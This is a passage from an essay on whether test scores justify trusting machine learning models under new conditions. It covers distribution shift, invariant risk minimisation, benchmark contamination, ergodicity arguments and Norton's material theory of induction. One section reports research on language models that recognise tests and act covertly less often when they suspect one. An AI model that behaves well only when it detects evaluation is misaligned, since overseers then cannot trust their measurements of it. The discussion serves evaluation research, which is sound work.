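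The largest differences came from tissue samples. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many models to decide whether a small image of tissue from a breast cancer patient contained any tumour. They then tested the models on samples from a hospital that was not in the training data and that stained and photographed tissue differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on samples like those in training, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from 95% down to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The spread remained after averaging over ten training runs of each model. Strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, reduced the spread considerably but did not eliminate it.

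A hospital that knew only the 95% test score could not tell whether it was buying an excellent model or a useless one. It could find out by having its pathologists label one image from each of 50 patients and comparing the model's answers with theirs. A model that guessed at random would get 40 or more right less than once in 80,000 tries, while a model with 95% accuracy would almost always get at least 40 right.

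Even without labels, the hospital could check how often copies of its model disagree. D'Amour and colleagues compared pairs of their ResNet-50 copies on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings. Two copies gave different answers for about 51% of these pictures, compared with 25% of ordinary pictures from the same categories. At least one of two conflicting answers must be wrong, so heavy disagreement is a warning. Agreement doesn't guarantee that the answers are right, because all the copies might have learned to look for ink.

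### Do better scores carry over?

Classical theory gives a limit on how much accuracy can change. If a model has accuracy $a$ on one source of data and $a'$ on another, then

$$|a - a'| \leq d,$$

where $d$ measures the distance between the sources. One such measure, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to the same event. In the skin classifier's clinic 10% of pictures were phone snapshots, and in the pharmacy's app 50% were. If nothing else changed, the distance is 0.4, and the 92% could fall to no lower than 52%. It actually fell to 68%. The guarantee is real, but it is loose, and the pharmacy has to know how different its pictures are before it can use it.

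Miller and colleagues found a much more regular pattern in practice. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on its original source against its accuracy on a new one. After they rescaled both accuracies, most of the points lay close to a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(a') = m\,\Phi^{-1}(a) + b.$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. If $m = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, for example, a model with 90% accuracy on the original source has about 78% on the new one, and a model with 95% has about 87%. The better model remains better, and someone who knew the line could predict each model's loss in accuracy from its original score.

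For 1,060 models trained on the small CIFAR-10 photographs, a straight line relating accuracy on the original test to accuracy on a newly collected version accounted for 99.7% of the variation in (rescaled) accuracy on the new version. The corresponding line for satellite images accounted for 98%, even though the new images were several years more recent than the training images and the researchers scored each model only on the region of the world where it did worst. Changing a network's size, the length of training or the number of examples changed its accuracy on both the original and new tests, but rarely moved the network off the line.

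Known exceptions to the pattern include the tissue samples and certain artificial distortions, such as random noise added to every pixel. For wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations, the line accounted for 88% of the variation among models first trained on ImageNet, but only 54% among those trained from scratch.

This is compatible with the results for the 50 copies of ResNet-50, whose ordinary scores did not predict their accuracy on altered pictures. Miller and colleagues compared models with very different scores, whereas the 50 copies all scored within a fraction of a point of each other. Similarly, height predicts weight fairly well among people in general, but not among people who are all 175 cm tall. D'Amour and colleagues' results contain both patterns. A larger network that scored 86.2% on ordinary photographs averaged 55.5% on the pixelated ones, compared with 19.7% for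 ResNet-50. Yet copies of this larger network still varied about eight times as much on the pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. Test scores are therefore decent evidence about which model will do better under new conditions when the scores differ a lot, but almost no evidence when they differ only slightly.

These measurements date from 2020 and 2021, and the networks were much smaller than current ones. Newer training methods help with some changes. In 2025 tests by Burgert and colleagues, the modern method for training ResNet-50 helped it with shuffled pictures, but the network still lost more of its accuracy than people did.

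### Keeping only stable relations

Invariant risk minimisation is a training method that is meant to prepare a model for changed conditions. Its best-known illustration is the task of telling cows from camels in photographs. People mostly photograph cows on grass and camels in deserts, so a network can classify nearly all such pictures correctly by using the landscape, but it will then fail on a cow on a beach.

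Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, suggest using photographs from two countries, with 80% of the cows on grass in one and 90% in the other. To complete the example, suppose that half the pictures from each country show camels, with 80% of the camels on sand in the first country and 90% in the second. Suppose also that when the network judges by an animal's shape, it can be right only 82% of the time in either country.

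If the builder pools equal numbers of pictures from both countries, the rule "grass means cow" is right 85% of the time. Empirical risk minimisation then produces a model that classifies by landscape whenever landscape and shape conflict. In a third country, where only 10% of cows are on grass and 10% of camels on sand, the landscape rule is right 10% of the time, while the shape rule is still right 82%.

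Invariant risk minimisation keeps the countries separate and looks for features that support the same best prediction in each. Grass fails, because an animal on grass is a cow 80% of the time in one country and 90% in the other. Shape passes, since the figure is 82% in both. The practical version of the method minimises

$$\sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_{w|w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big],$$

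where $\Phi$ is the model, $R^e$ its average error in country $e$, and $\lambda$ a number that the builder chooses. The second term is a penalty. It measures whether the error in that country would change if someone multiplied the model's outputs by a number slightly different from 1, which makes its predictions more or less confident. A model that gives "cow" a probability of 85% whenever it detects grass is too confident in the first country and not confident enough in the second, so it incurs a penalty in both. A model that goes by shape and gives 82% incurs none.

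The method still assumes that stable relations will carry over to the next source, and it needs sources between which the misleading relations vary. If 85% of the cows had been on grass in both countries, grass would have looked as stable as shape, and the method would have kept it. Two random halves of one collection would be useless for the same reason. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for a class of linear problems, a relation that is stable across enough sufficiently varied sources will hold in every other source their theory allows. But the number of sources required can grow with the number of features, and they could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models such as neural networks.

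Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the method's four inventors, later tested it against plain empirical risk minimisation. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared nine training methods on seven collections of images, each with several sources, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They hid one source at a time, trained on the others, and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They also compared three ways of choosing each method's settings, such as $\lambda$. One collection, coloured digits, was designed to resemble the cow problem, with colour in place of grass. The table gives average accuracy on the hidden source, in per cent.

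| Data used to choose the settings | All seven collections: plain | All seven: invariant | Coloured digits: plain | Coloured digits: invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training sources | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training source left out in turn | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Data from the hidden source | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

On average, invariant risk minimisation made almost no difference, and none of the other methods beat plain training by more than one point. Invariant risk minimisation had a clear advantage on the coloured digits only when the researchers used data from the hidden source to choose the settings. Somebody with labelled pictures from the new place could add them to the training data instead.

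This is compatible with the reasoning about cows, which helps when a misleading feature changes between the training sources and the builder can find suitable settings. The comparison rarely met these conditions. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) offers another explanation, that such penalties raise the training error so much that accuracy suffers everywhere. It proposes minimising the penalty only among models that already have the lowest possible training error, and reports results that support this explanation. In the cow example, however, a strict version of that constraint would exclude the shape rule, because it makes more mistakes on the training pictures than the grass rule.

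Plain training did so well partly because of data augmentation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cropped, flipped and recoloured the training pictures at random, which taught the networks to ignore such changes. This works if the builders have guessed correctly which changes don't matter, so it also adds human assumptions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call the assumptions behind all these methods, including plain training, untestable, but once a model is in use, people at the new place can test them by labelling some cases and counting the mistakes.

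### When nobody can check the answer

Sometimes nobody can check directly whether a program's output is right. Spelda and Stritecky discuss one such case, pictures of black holes, which are too far away to visit. Astronomers make these pictures by combining signals from radio telescopes in different parts of the world. The signals are noisy and have large gaps, so many different images fit them. To choose one, some programs first learn what small patches of an image usually look like, either from everyday photographs or from simulated black holes. They then look for an image that fits the signals and consists of likely patches.

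Reconstructions of ancient climates have a similar difficulty. Researchers infer past temperatures from ice, tree rings, corals and lake sediments. A model can learn how tree rings relate to temperature from years with thermometer readings, and a builder can test it by holding out some of those years. The test does not cover earlier periods, so to apply the model to the climate of three million years ago, researchers must assume that the same processes operated then. If trees responded differently to warmth when the air contained a different amount of carbon dioxide, the model could be wrong about the distant past despite a perfect test score.

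Spelda and Stritecky think it doesn't matter whether the programs learn from simulated or natural images, because either way someone has to assume that the target is like the training data. But comparing the results from both kinds of images is one of the few checks available. If a program finds the same bright ring after learning from street scenes and after learning from simulated black holes, the ring probably came from the signals rather than the training images. The astronomers could also simulate signals from an object without a ring and see whether the program adds one. These checks would not reveal an error that all the versions share, such as a faulty telescope, but passing them would still give astronomers more reason to trust the picture.

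### When someone changes the data on purpose

The new conditions may also depend on the model. Suppose an email filter stops 99% of spam in a test. A sender who tries 100 different wordings, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works:

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

If the sender then uses that wording a million times, the filter's accuracy on next month's mail will fall far below 99%. The original figure was correct for mail whose senders had not adapted to the filter.

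An adversary can change the messages a finished filter receives or tamper with its training data, for instance by getting spam labelled as ordinary mail. If the adversary can also tamper with the held-out data, the filter may still pass its test. Attacks on finished models often exploit the predictive features that people cannot see.

Spelda and Stritecky describe two extreme assumptions a builder could make. One is that there are no adversaries, which is naive. The other is that adversaries have unlimited power, in which case past data are no guide, as in the no-free-lunch theorems. Builders therefore have to assume something in between, based on what they know about likely attackers. They can pay skilled people to attack the filter before release. If those people fail, that is evidence that equally skilled attackers with the same tools and time will also fail, but it is much weaker evidence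 about attackers with more resources.

### Models that recognise tests

Recent language models can behave differently when there are signs that they are being tested, such as an artificial-looking scenario. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that the situation was probably a test, and were less likely to act covertly when they did. Models may therefore behave well in a test partly because of signs that it is a test.

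Suppose, for illustration, that a model breaks a rule in 1% of the cases it treats as tests and in 10% of all others. If it recognises 80% of the test cases, the measured rate is

$$0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 2.8\%.$$

The model's failure rate is 2.8% on a test where it recognises 80% of the cases as tests, but 10% in real use, where it treats nothing as a test. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the 2.8% more precise. More realistic tests would help. If the model recognised only 20% of the cases, the measured rate would rise to 8.2%, and a straight line through the two results would give the correct 10% for cases it never recognises.

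This calculation requires knowing which tests the model recognised. Reading the model's written reasoning may not be enough to find out, because its output can depend on a clue that doesn't appear there. The line would also be misleading if the realistic tests differed from the artificial ones in some other way, such as difficulty. Builders can learn something from such tests, but they have to investigate both how the model behaves and how it distinguishes tests from real use.

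### Test problems in the training data

A test score can also be wrong about the very conditions it was meant to measure. The margin of error for 920 right answers out of 1,000 applied only if the builders had fixed the model before they looked at the test cases. If the test problems were in the training data, a model may have memorised the answers, and its score will be too high even for new problems from the same source. Suppose a model can solve 60% of new problems but has memorised the solutions to 30% of the test. It will score

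$$0.3 \times 100\% + 0.7 \times 60\% = 72\%.$$

Builders who train language models on much of the public internet can easily include test problems by accident. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, describe the case of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of programming ability. Each problem was a real fault or request from a public software project, and a model solved it if its changes passed the project's own automatic tests. The best systems scored around 80%. In February 2026, OpenAI announced it would stop reporting results on the benchmark. OpenAI's staff had found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions without looking them up, which strongly suggests that the solutions had been in the models' training data.

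OpenAI's staff also examined 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some of the automatic tests rejected solutions that worked. The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole 500-problem benchmark, because the staff had selected problems that the model had trouble with. If all the other problems were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed.

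Memorised solutions make the benchmark score too high, while tests that reject correct solutions make it too low. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that the benchmark overstated what models can do. That may well be true, but the flawed tests are not evidence for it. These tests do make memorisation harder to rule out, because a model that has seen the accepted solution can pass a problem on which an equally good original solution would fail.

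Landgrebe and Smith also compare SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, a later test that includes software its makers kept off the public internet. When SWE-bench Pro was released in 2025, leading models scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that part of this gap is due to difficulty, since the makers of SWE-bench Pro deliberately chose longer and harder tasks. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of unfamiliarity, someone would have to write new problems as similar as possible to the old ones. Researchers took this approach when they made the new version of the CIFAR-10 test that Miller and colleagues used.

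Landgrebe and Smith cite a 2026 review of 55 studies, which concluded that no existing method reliably detects all kinds of contamination with all kinds of access to a model. A high score on a public test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and outsiders usually can't calculate how much weaker.

### Can anyone sample the human world adequately?

Landgrebe and Smith argue that no test score can guarantee future performance in human environments, and that artificial general intelligence, a machine with the general abilities of a person, is impossible.

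Their argument depends on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player flips a fair coin, and the player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 for a win or 0.6 for a loss. Average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round, because $(1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05$. But a player who wins and loses equally often loses about 5% a round, because $\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.949$. After 100 rounds, average wealth has grown about 130-fold because a few players have been very lucky, while the typical player has about half a per cent of the original stake.

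Landgrebe and Smith claim that people and their surroundings are complex systems that generate non-ergodic behaviour. If so, the data a model receives in use will always come from a different distribution than its training and test data, and low test error "provides no guarantee as to future performance". They conclude that no model can learn to reproduce human behaviour, because no one can collect an adequate sample of it.

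However, a process can be non-ergodic and still be easy to learn. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, and someone draws one at random and tosses it forever. In any one history the share of heads approaches either 90% or 10%, but the average over all histories is 50%, so the process is not ergodic. If the first ten tosses give nine heads, the odds that this is the 90% coin are $9^8$, or about 43 million, to 1. A learner can then predict heads and be right about 90% of the time. Even in Peters's gamble, the coin's chance of landing heads is the same in every round.

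Landgrebe and Smith say that simple examples like the gamble don't apply to real complex systems, which they think lack the necessary recurrent patterns. But then their argument depends on the lack of patterns, which ergodicity does not establish. Whether a particular part of the human world has lasting patterns is a factual question, and the answer may differ between handwriting and the stock market.

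The other problem is the step from "no guarantee" to a conclusion about what machines will be able to do. They are right that a test score doesn't guarantee accuracy under unknown new conditions. But no induction provides a guarantee. A score is evidence if it is more likely when the model will do well in the new place than when it will do badly. Suppose half of the models a hospital might buy would work well there. Of those, 80% score at least 95% on the original test, compared with 40% of the models that would not work well. A model with such a score then has a probability of

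$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = \frac{2}{3}$$

of working well at the hospital. Before the test the probability was one half. Two-thirds might be enough for sorting holiday photographs, though not for reading biopsies, where the hospital would want to label some of its own samples first.

Test scores vary in how well they predict performance under new conditions. Scores on the original CIFAR-10 test predicted accuracy on the new version almost perfectly. Scores predicted very little for the tissue samples, and for spam they can become misleading within weeks. An argument that treats every change of distribution alike cannot explain these differences.

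The argument would also apply to people. Landgrebe and Smith believe that human brains can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. But a patient who expects an experienced doctor to handle an unusual case is relying on how doctors have done in the past, in the same changing world. If past cases can't support expectations about a program because the future comes from a different distribution, they can't support the patient's expectation about the doctor either. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that brains work differently from trained models. That may be so, but their argument would then depend on that difference rather than on what samples can show.

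Landgrebe and Smith admit that a compromised test does not show that a model lacks an ability, and that models still make measurable, if smaller, progress on tests that resist contamination. They also predict that continually renewed tests will show that machines cannot cope with sequences absent from their training data. In its general form, this prediction already looks doubtful, because language models have had some success with invented names and newly generated grid puzzles. However, the puzzles used familiar concepts such as "inside and outside", so they depart less from the training data than the open-ended situations Landgrebe and Smith have in mind.

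## Can knowledge of a particular domain justify trusting a model there?

The inference "the model did well on the test, so it will do well on new cases" was reliable from the CIFAR-10 test to newly collected photographs, but not from one hospital's tissue samples to another's, even though its form was the same in both cases. According to John Norton's material theory of induction, some fact about the subject matter makes an inductive inference good, and its form never does.

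### Bismuth and wax

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences of the form "some As are Bs, therefore all As are Bs". The first is "some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, therefore all samples of bismuth do", and the second is "some samples of wax melt at 91°C, therefore all samples of wax do". Chemists routinely make inferences like the one about bismuth after measuring a few samples, but the one about wax is very weak.

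John Stuart Mill asked in the nineteenth century why a single instance is sometimes enough for a general conclusion, while in other cases countless instances establish very little. He thought anyone who could answer this would have solved the problem of induction. Norton answers that we can infer the melting point of bismuth from one sample because bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties. (He says "generally" because a few elements, such as sulphur, come in several forms with different melting points.) In his terminology, this fact about elements "licenses" the inference. No such fact licenses the same inference about wax, because "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which can melt at different temperatures.

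Requiring the As to be uniform does not rescue the general rule. Samples of bismuth differ in shape and location, so the rule would have to specify which respects matter. Requiring uniformity "in whatever respects make the rule work" is empty, and mentioning elements and melting points means the rule is no longer universal. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine suggested limiting such inferences to natural kinds, which would exclude "grue". Norton replies that we find out which kinds are natural from our current scientific theories, so the inferences would still depend on facts about the domain.

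The salt in Sterkenburg's example of the chemist comes from a real case. Marie Curie isolated a tenth of a gram of radium chloride and concluded from this one sample that radium chloride forms crystals like those of barium chloride. In *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference*, Norton (2022) points out that the general rule would equally have allowed her to conclude that all radium chloride is in Paris. She knew to generalise the crystal form because of the principle about crystals in Sterkenburg's example, which earlier chemists had established.

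Relying on a fact about elements is also more practical than relying on a universal rule, because people can look for evidence about elements, while it is nearly impossible to judge how reliable a rule is across all subjects. Norton describes this as moving the risk of error from the rule to the fact, where people can assess it and often reduce it.

### Does this dissolve Hume's problem?

Modern versions of the problem of induction add a regress to Hume's circle. If we support one universal rule of induction with another, we need a third to support the second, and so on without end. But if good inductions rest on many separate facts, there is no universal rule to justify, and Norton concludes that the problem cannot be stated.

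One objection is that chemists learned by induction that elements are uniform, and that induction must have needed a licensing fact too, which someone also had to learn. Thomas Kelly and John Worrall asked how anyone could have begun, since people who knew only particular observations would have had no general fact to license a first general conclusion. Gerhard Schurz and Paul Thorn added that the licensing facts would have to become more and more general as we trace them back, until we needed something like the uniformity assumption again.

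Norton, in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* (2024), answers that scientific support does not run in levels from the general to the particular. For instance, archaeologists have used radiocarbon dating to check dates derived from historical evidence, and historical dates to check and calibrate radiocarbon dating. In a summary of the book, Norton (2025) compares a mature science to an arch, in which the stones on each side hold up those on the other. Builders put up an arch with temporary scaffolding, and scientists similarly begin with a hypothesis that would license the inference they want. They must then find independent support for the hypothesis, an obligation he calls an inductive debt.

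Some inferences rest on assumptions that are never justified. Astronomers in Ptolemy's tradition calculated the distances of the planets by assuming that the spheres carrying them were packed as closely as possible. Nobody found independent support for this assumption, so the distances turned out to have no basis. Copernicus also derived distances, by assuming that the planets circle the sun, and his assumption later received a great deal of support, especially from Newton's mechanics.

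This is a good account of how a science gets started, but Hume's doubt applies to the whole arch. Suppose someone believes that samples of an element are uniform until 2100, and that every melting point will then rise by ten degrees. With matching changes to the rest of physics and chemistry, their arch would fit every observation so far, and its stones would support each other as well as ours do. No evidence collected before 2100 could favour one system over the other. This is a problem for Norton's view that competition between rival systems is unstable because new evidence strengthens one at the other's expense.

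Norton has explained how scientists support one induction with others, which is what they need in practice. In *Author's responses*, Norton (2020) compares people who still have doubts to a novice engineer who finds that every beam in a building has good support, yet doubts that the building can stand. But an engineer might reasonably want to check the ground as well, and a sceptic can still ask why any of these inductions should hold tomorrow.

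Skeels, in *A Tale of Two Nortons*, raises a different difficulty. If a fact licenses an inference whether or not anyone knows it, a defender of universal rules can also say that the facts justify the rule wherever it works, and scientists would still have to decide which inferences to make. If scientists must know the fact before they make the inference, the regress returns. Norton replies that his single theory answers two questions. An induction is good if the fact that licenses it is true, and people can know that it is good only if they have established that fact. He adds that anyone who defends a rule by appealing to facts has become a material theorist.

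De Grefte, in *Epistemic Benefits of the Material Theory of Induction*, suspects that Norton's solution depends on externalism, the view that something a person is unaware of can justify their belief. Norton denies this, because his theory concerns how facts support conclusions rather than what people believe. The distinction matters to a hospital that buys the skin classifier. If the hospital's pictures resemble the clinic's in the right ways, the inference from the test score was good, even if the hospital chose the model by tossing a coin. But the hospital needs evidence of that resemblance to be entitled to rely on the model.

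### From the test to a new place

Norton points out that an inference from a sample to a population depends on the fact that every individual had the same chance of selection. A hospital with 40,000 pictures in its archive can easily make this true by picking 500 of them with a random number generator. It can then have doctors label those pictures and use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the model's error rate, without knowing anything about how the model works. This licenses a conclusion only about the archive, so the hospital needs other facts to extend the result to next year's patients.

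An example shows how such facts help. Suppose a laboratory trains a model to estimate the concentration of a blue dye in water from how much light the water absorbs. Each training sample contains a known amount of dye in clean water and is measured in a glass tube 1 cm wide. Empirical risk minimisation over straight lines returns the rule $c = 10A$, where $A$ is the absorbance and $c$ is the concentration in milligrams per litre. On 200 held-out samples, the model's estimates are off by about 1% on average. A factory now wants to use the model on its waste water.

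Chemists know that in a dilute solution

$$A = k\,l\,c,$$

where $l$ is the width of the tube and $k$ is a constant for the substance and the colour of light. In the laboratory, $k$ was 0.1 and $l$ was 1, which gives the rule that the model learned. Nobody had to supply this law during training, but it shows where the rule will hold. It should work in another laboratory that uses the same dye, light and width of tube, because samples of a pure compound absorb light in the same way, much as samples of bismuth melt at the same temperature.

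If the factory uses a tube 2 cm wide, water with 4 mg of dye per litre has an absorbance of 0.8, and the model estimates 8 mg per litre. The error rises from 1% to 100%, but someone who knows the law can correct it by halving the estimate, without collecting new training data.

Waste water is also more like wax than bismuth, since the name covers many different mixtures. If other substances in the water add 0.15 to the absorbance, water with 4 mg of dye per litre has an absorbance of 0.55 in a 1 cm tube, and the model's estimate is 5.5. An engineer couldn't detect this error by adding another 2 mg of dye per litre, because the other substances add 0.15 both before and after. The estimate would rise by exactly 2, to 7.5, just as it should. She should instead test waste water from before the dye goes in, for which the model's estimate would be 1.5 instead of 0. She could then subtract 1.5 from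 every estimate, provided that the other substances don't vary from day to day.

Nobody has a comparable law for photographs of moles, but the hospital can still break its problem into facts that it can check. If 70% of its pictures are close-ups and the rest are phone snapshots, and the model is as accurate on each kind as it was at the clinic (98% for close-ups and 38% for phone snapshots), its overall accuracy at the hospital will be 80%. The hospital can count the close-ups. Whether the clinic's accuracies carry over depends on how similar the two places are in such things as lens, lighting, the proportions of different diseases, and the range of patients' skin tones. The hospital can look these up in its records, and have doctors label some pictures of each kind to see whether it has overlooked anything.

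The material theory is easy to apply too loosely, because whenever a model succeeds in a new place, we can say afterwards that some fact must have licensed the inference. Saying that the hospital's pictures resemble the clinic's "in the relevant respects" is little help until someone specifies those respects. Norton's requirement that people discharge their inductive debts rules out such empty appeals, because it requires them to support the licensing fact separately from the success it is meant to explain.

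Sometimes nobody can identify the fact. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* (Peden, 2021) discusses a thought experiment by Richard Dawid that seems to include reasonable inductions that no local facts support. Builders may face something similar. If a model has worked in all thirty hospitals that tried it, most people would expect it to work in the next one, even if nobody could explain why. Norton could answer that the hospitals share something that justifies this expectation, such as similar equipment. But until someone identifies the shared feature, the next hospital can't check whether it has that feature too.

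### Lottery tickets

The facts so far concerned the setting where people use a model. In *Why and how to construct an epistemic justification of machine learning?* (2024), Spelda and Stritecky apply Norton's theory to training, asking what justifies a network's choice among the many rules that fit its training data. They answer that complexity regularisation, meaning anything that steers training toward simpler rules, justifies the choice as long as it moves the risk of error from the network's general design to facts about the particular domain.

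Their main example is the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2019. It holds that a large network contains a small subnetwork that can reach similar accuracy when trained alone. To find one, researchers record the network's random starting strengths and train it as usual. They then remove the weakest connections, say 20% of them, reset the rest to their recorded starting strengths, and train again. After ten rounds, about 11% of the connections remain, since $0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$. Frankle and Carbin found subnetworks of roughly this size that matched the full network on small image collections. The original starting strengths were like the numbers on a winning ticket, since the subnetworks did worse with new random ones.

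Spelda and Stritecky compare this pruning to a chemist learning that a substance is an element. The full network is a general-purpose design that could fit photographs, sounds or random labels. Pruning adapts it to one dataset, so the conclusion depends less on the general design and more on local facts.

The argument works best as an explanation of where a bias can come from. A builder can start with an all-purpose network and end with one suited to a particular task, so nobody has to defend a single bias for every domain. A small subnetwork that does well on held-out data is also evidence that the data contain a pattern, because no network can predict new random labels.

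Spelda and Stritecky also recognise that the usual mathematical guarantees may not be available for large networks. A rough calculation shows that pruning does not by itself restore them. The guarantee for Tenenbaum's 5,083 rules multiplied the number of rules by $0.9^n$. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, the same calculation allows about $2^{7{,}600}$ rules. The convolutional network that memorised random labels had about 1.65 million connections. If pruning left a tenth of them, and each could take only two values, there would still be $2^{165{,}000}$ possible rules.

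They therefore turn to stability. A learning method is stable if changing one training example makes little difference to the rule it returns. They accept that empirical risk minimisation may be unstable for large networks in general, but use the lottery ticket hypothesis and Norton's theory to define a local stability for the domain at hand. Without something like this, empirical risk minimisation would give equal support to every rule that fits the data, as it did with the nineteen polynomials.

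But a stable method can still return the wrong rule. If the clinic's worrying moles had ink rings around them, pruning might well leave a small subnetwork that detects ink. Removing one photograph would hardly change the subnetwork, and it would do well on held-out pictures from the same clinic. It would have adapted to a fact in the training data that doesn't justify any inference about other hospitals.

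The argument only restates that the network succeeds if nobody can name the facts to which it has adapted. Norton could name the facts about bismuth that license the inference. If our only evidence that a pruned network has found the right local facts is its high test score, then saying that it works because it adapted to local facts adds nothing to saying that it works. Pruning would help more if the smaller network were easier to inspect. Researchers might then discover that it relies on ink, predict that it will fail on pictures without ink, and test the prediction.

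An argument about pruning also does not explain why we should trust the unpruned networks that people often use, unless we accept a stronger conjecture than the lottery ticket hypothesis. The online essay *Exploring the lottery ticket hypothesis* separates the hypothesis from this conjecture, which is that training a large network works by finding and training a winning subnetwork inside it. The experiments show that such subnetworks exist, but a large network might succeed for other reasons.

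In a draft paper, Sterkenburg (2025) defends a preference for simplicity without relying on local facts of this kind. He argues that trading off fit against simplicity is a good means to accurate prediction. The method he defends, structural risk minimisation, arranges hypothesis classes from simple to complex and adds a larger penalty to the training error for more complex ones. Like the defence of cross-validation he wrote with Grünwald, this argument justifies a way of learning relative to the classes a builder has chosen. It does not show whether those classes suit the hospital.

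### A good record without understanding

Reliabilists think that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, so people often don't need to know how a method works. For example, a child who sees a dog in good light is justified in believing that a dog is there, even though she knows nothing about optics.

Durán (2023), in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, applies this idea to trained models. Durán justifies belief in a model's output by looking for signs of reliability outside the algorithm, such as how well people have validated it. Advocates of transparency instead want to justify that belief by showing how the algorithm computed the output. Durán's approach can justify belief in the outputs of large networks, even though nobody fully understands their inner workings.

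Instruments and human experts are the most familiar cases in which people trust something they can't check for themselves. Engineers can explain how a thermometer works, and therefore when it will go wrong. Patients can't inspect a doctor's brain, but they can ask for her reasons and rely on the medical school that examined her. A trained network fits neither case. A skin classifier's mechanism isn't understood, and it can't defend its diagnosis. A language model can produce reasons, but they may not describe how it arrived at its output.

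A reliabilist can reply that people have often trusted things before they understood them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. But they knew that each tablet contained the same compound, and this licensing fact made the record of earlier tablets good evidence about new ones.

Andrew Smart and co-authors object that reliability is not enough when using a model needs moral justification. Suppose a model that advises social workers on removing children from their homes is right 95% of the time. Parents whose child is removed by mistake are entitled to reasons and an appeal, which a good record does not provide. Smart and co-authors recommend human procedures around the model's output in such cases. This is a sound objection to acting on the record alone, but the record may still justify believing the model's output.

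A change of conditions is a more direct problem for reliabilism. When the skin classifier labels a phone snapshot from the clinic, we can describe the process as classifying the clinic's pictures, which the model usually gets right, or as classifying snapshots, which it usually gets wrong. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such descriptions the generality problem. Here the second description is clearly better, but we can tell only because we know that the kind of picture affects the model's errors. We need such facts about the domain to decide which of the model's past successes and failures are relevant to a new case.

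Norton argues that reliabilism also faces a problem like Hume's. A process that has been reliable so far might not remain so, and concluding that it will is an induction. Reliabilists can answer that a belief is justified if the process is in fact reliable, whether or not anyone can show that it is. But a hospital has to decide whether to use the model before it knows whether the model is reliable.

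People who know the right fact can draw conclusions about places where they have no record. Galileo inferred the heights of mountains on the moon by comparing their shadows with those of mountains on earth. He could not go to the moon to check, but Norton points out that the inference was justified because light travels in straight lines in both places.

The fact doesn't have to explain how a model works. Someone who doesn't understand the network could still use the straight-line pattern that Miller and colleagues found to predict its accuracy on another new collection of photographs, but the pattern holds only in some domains. A hospital that doesn't know whether it holds for its own pictures can judge the model only by how it has performed elsewhere, until the hospital labels some of those pictures.

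## Can a record of past success justify relying on a model?

Anyone who relies on a model because it has done well elsewhere is using induction, so Hume's doubt applies to them too. In the 1930s the philosopher Hans Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove induction will succeed, but thought there was a reason to use it anyway. According to Schurz (2021), Reichenbach aimed to show that induction can be expected to do at least as well as any competing method, which could be true even if they all did badly.

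### Reichenbach's argument

Reichenbach's version of induction was the straight rule, which uses the share observed so far as the estimate for the long run. If it has rained on 30 of the last 100 days, the estimate for the long-run share of rainy days is 30%.

If the share of rainy days eventually settles at some value, estimates based on the share observed so far will converge on that value. Otherwise, there is no value to find, so every method fails. Reichenbach concluded that induction succeeds if any method does.

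As Sterkenburg notes in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, infinitely many other methods pass the same test, such as adding ten percentage points to every estimate for the first million days and then switching to the straight rule. A worse problem is that the weather could be predictable even if the share of rainy days never settled. Suppose one rainy day is followed by two dry days, four rainy ones, eight dry ones and so on. The share of rainy days then swings forever between about one third and two thirds. Someone who knows the pattern gets every day right, while someone who predicts rain whenever at least half the days so far have been rainy gets about a third of the days wrong, because the running share takes about a third of each spell to cross one half. The philosopher Wesley Salmon gave the more extreme example of an oracle who foresees what will happen.

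Reichenbach replied that induction would also cover the oracle's success, since a person who had seen the oracle succeed many times would expect it to succeed again. But this uses the straight rule both to predict the weather and to judge other predictors. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, points out that Reichenbach never showed anyone could carry out this strategy.

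### Induction applied to methods

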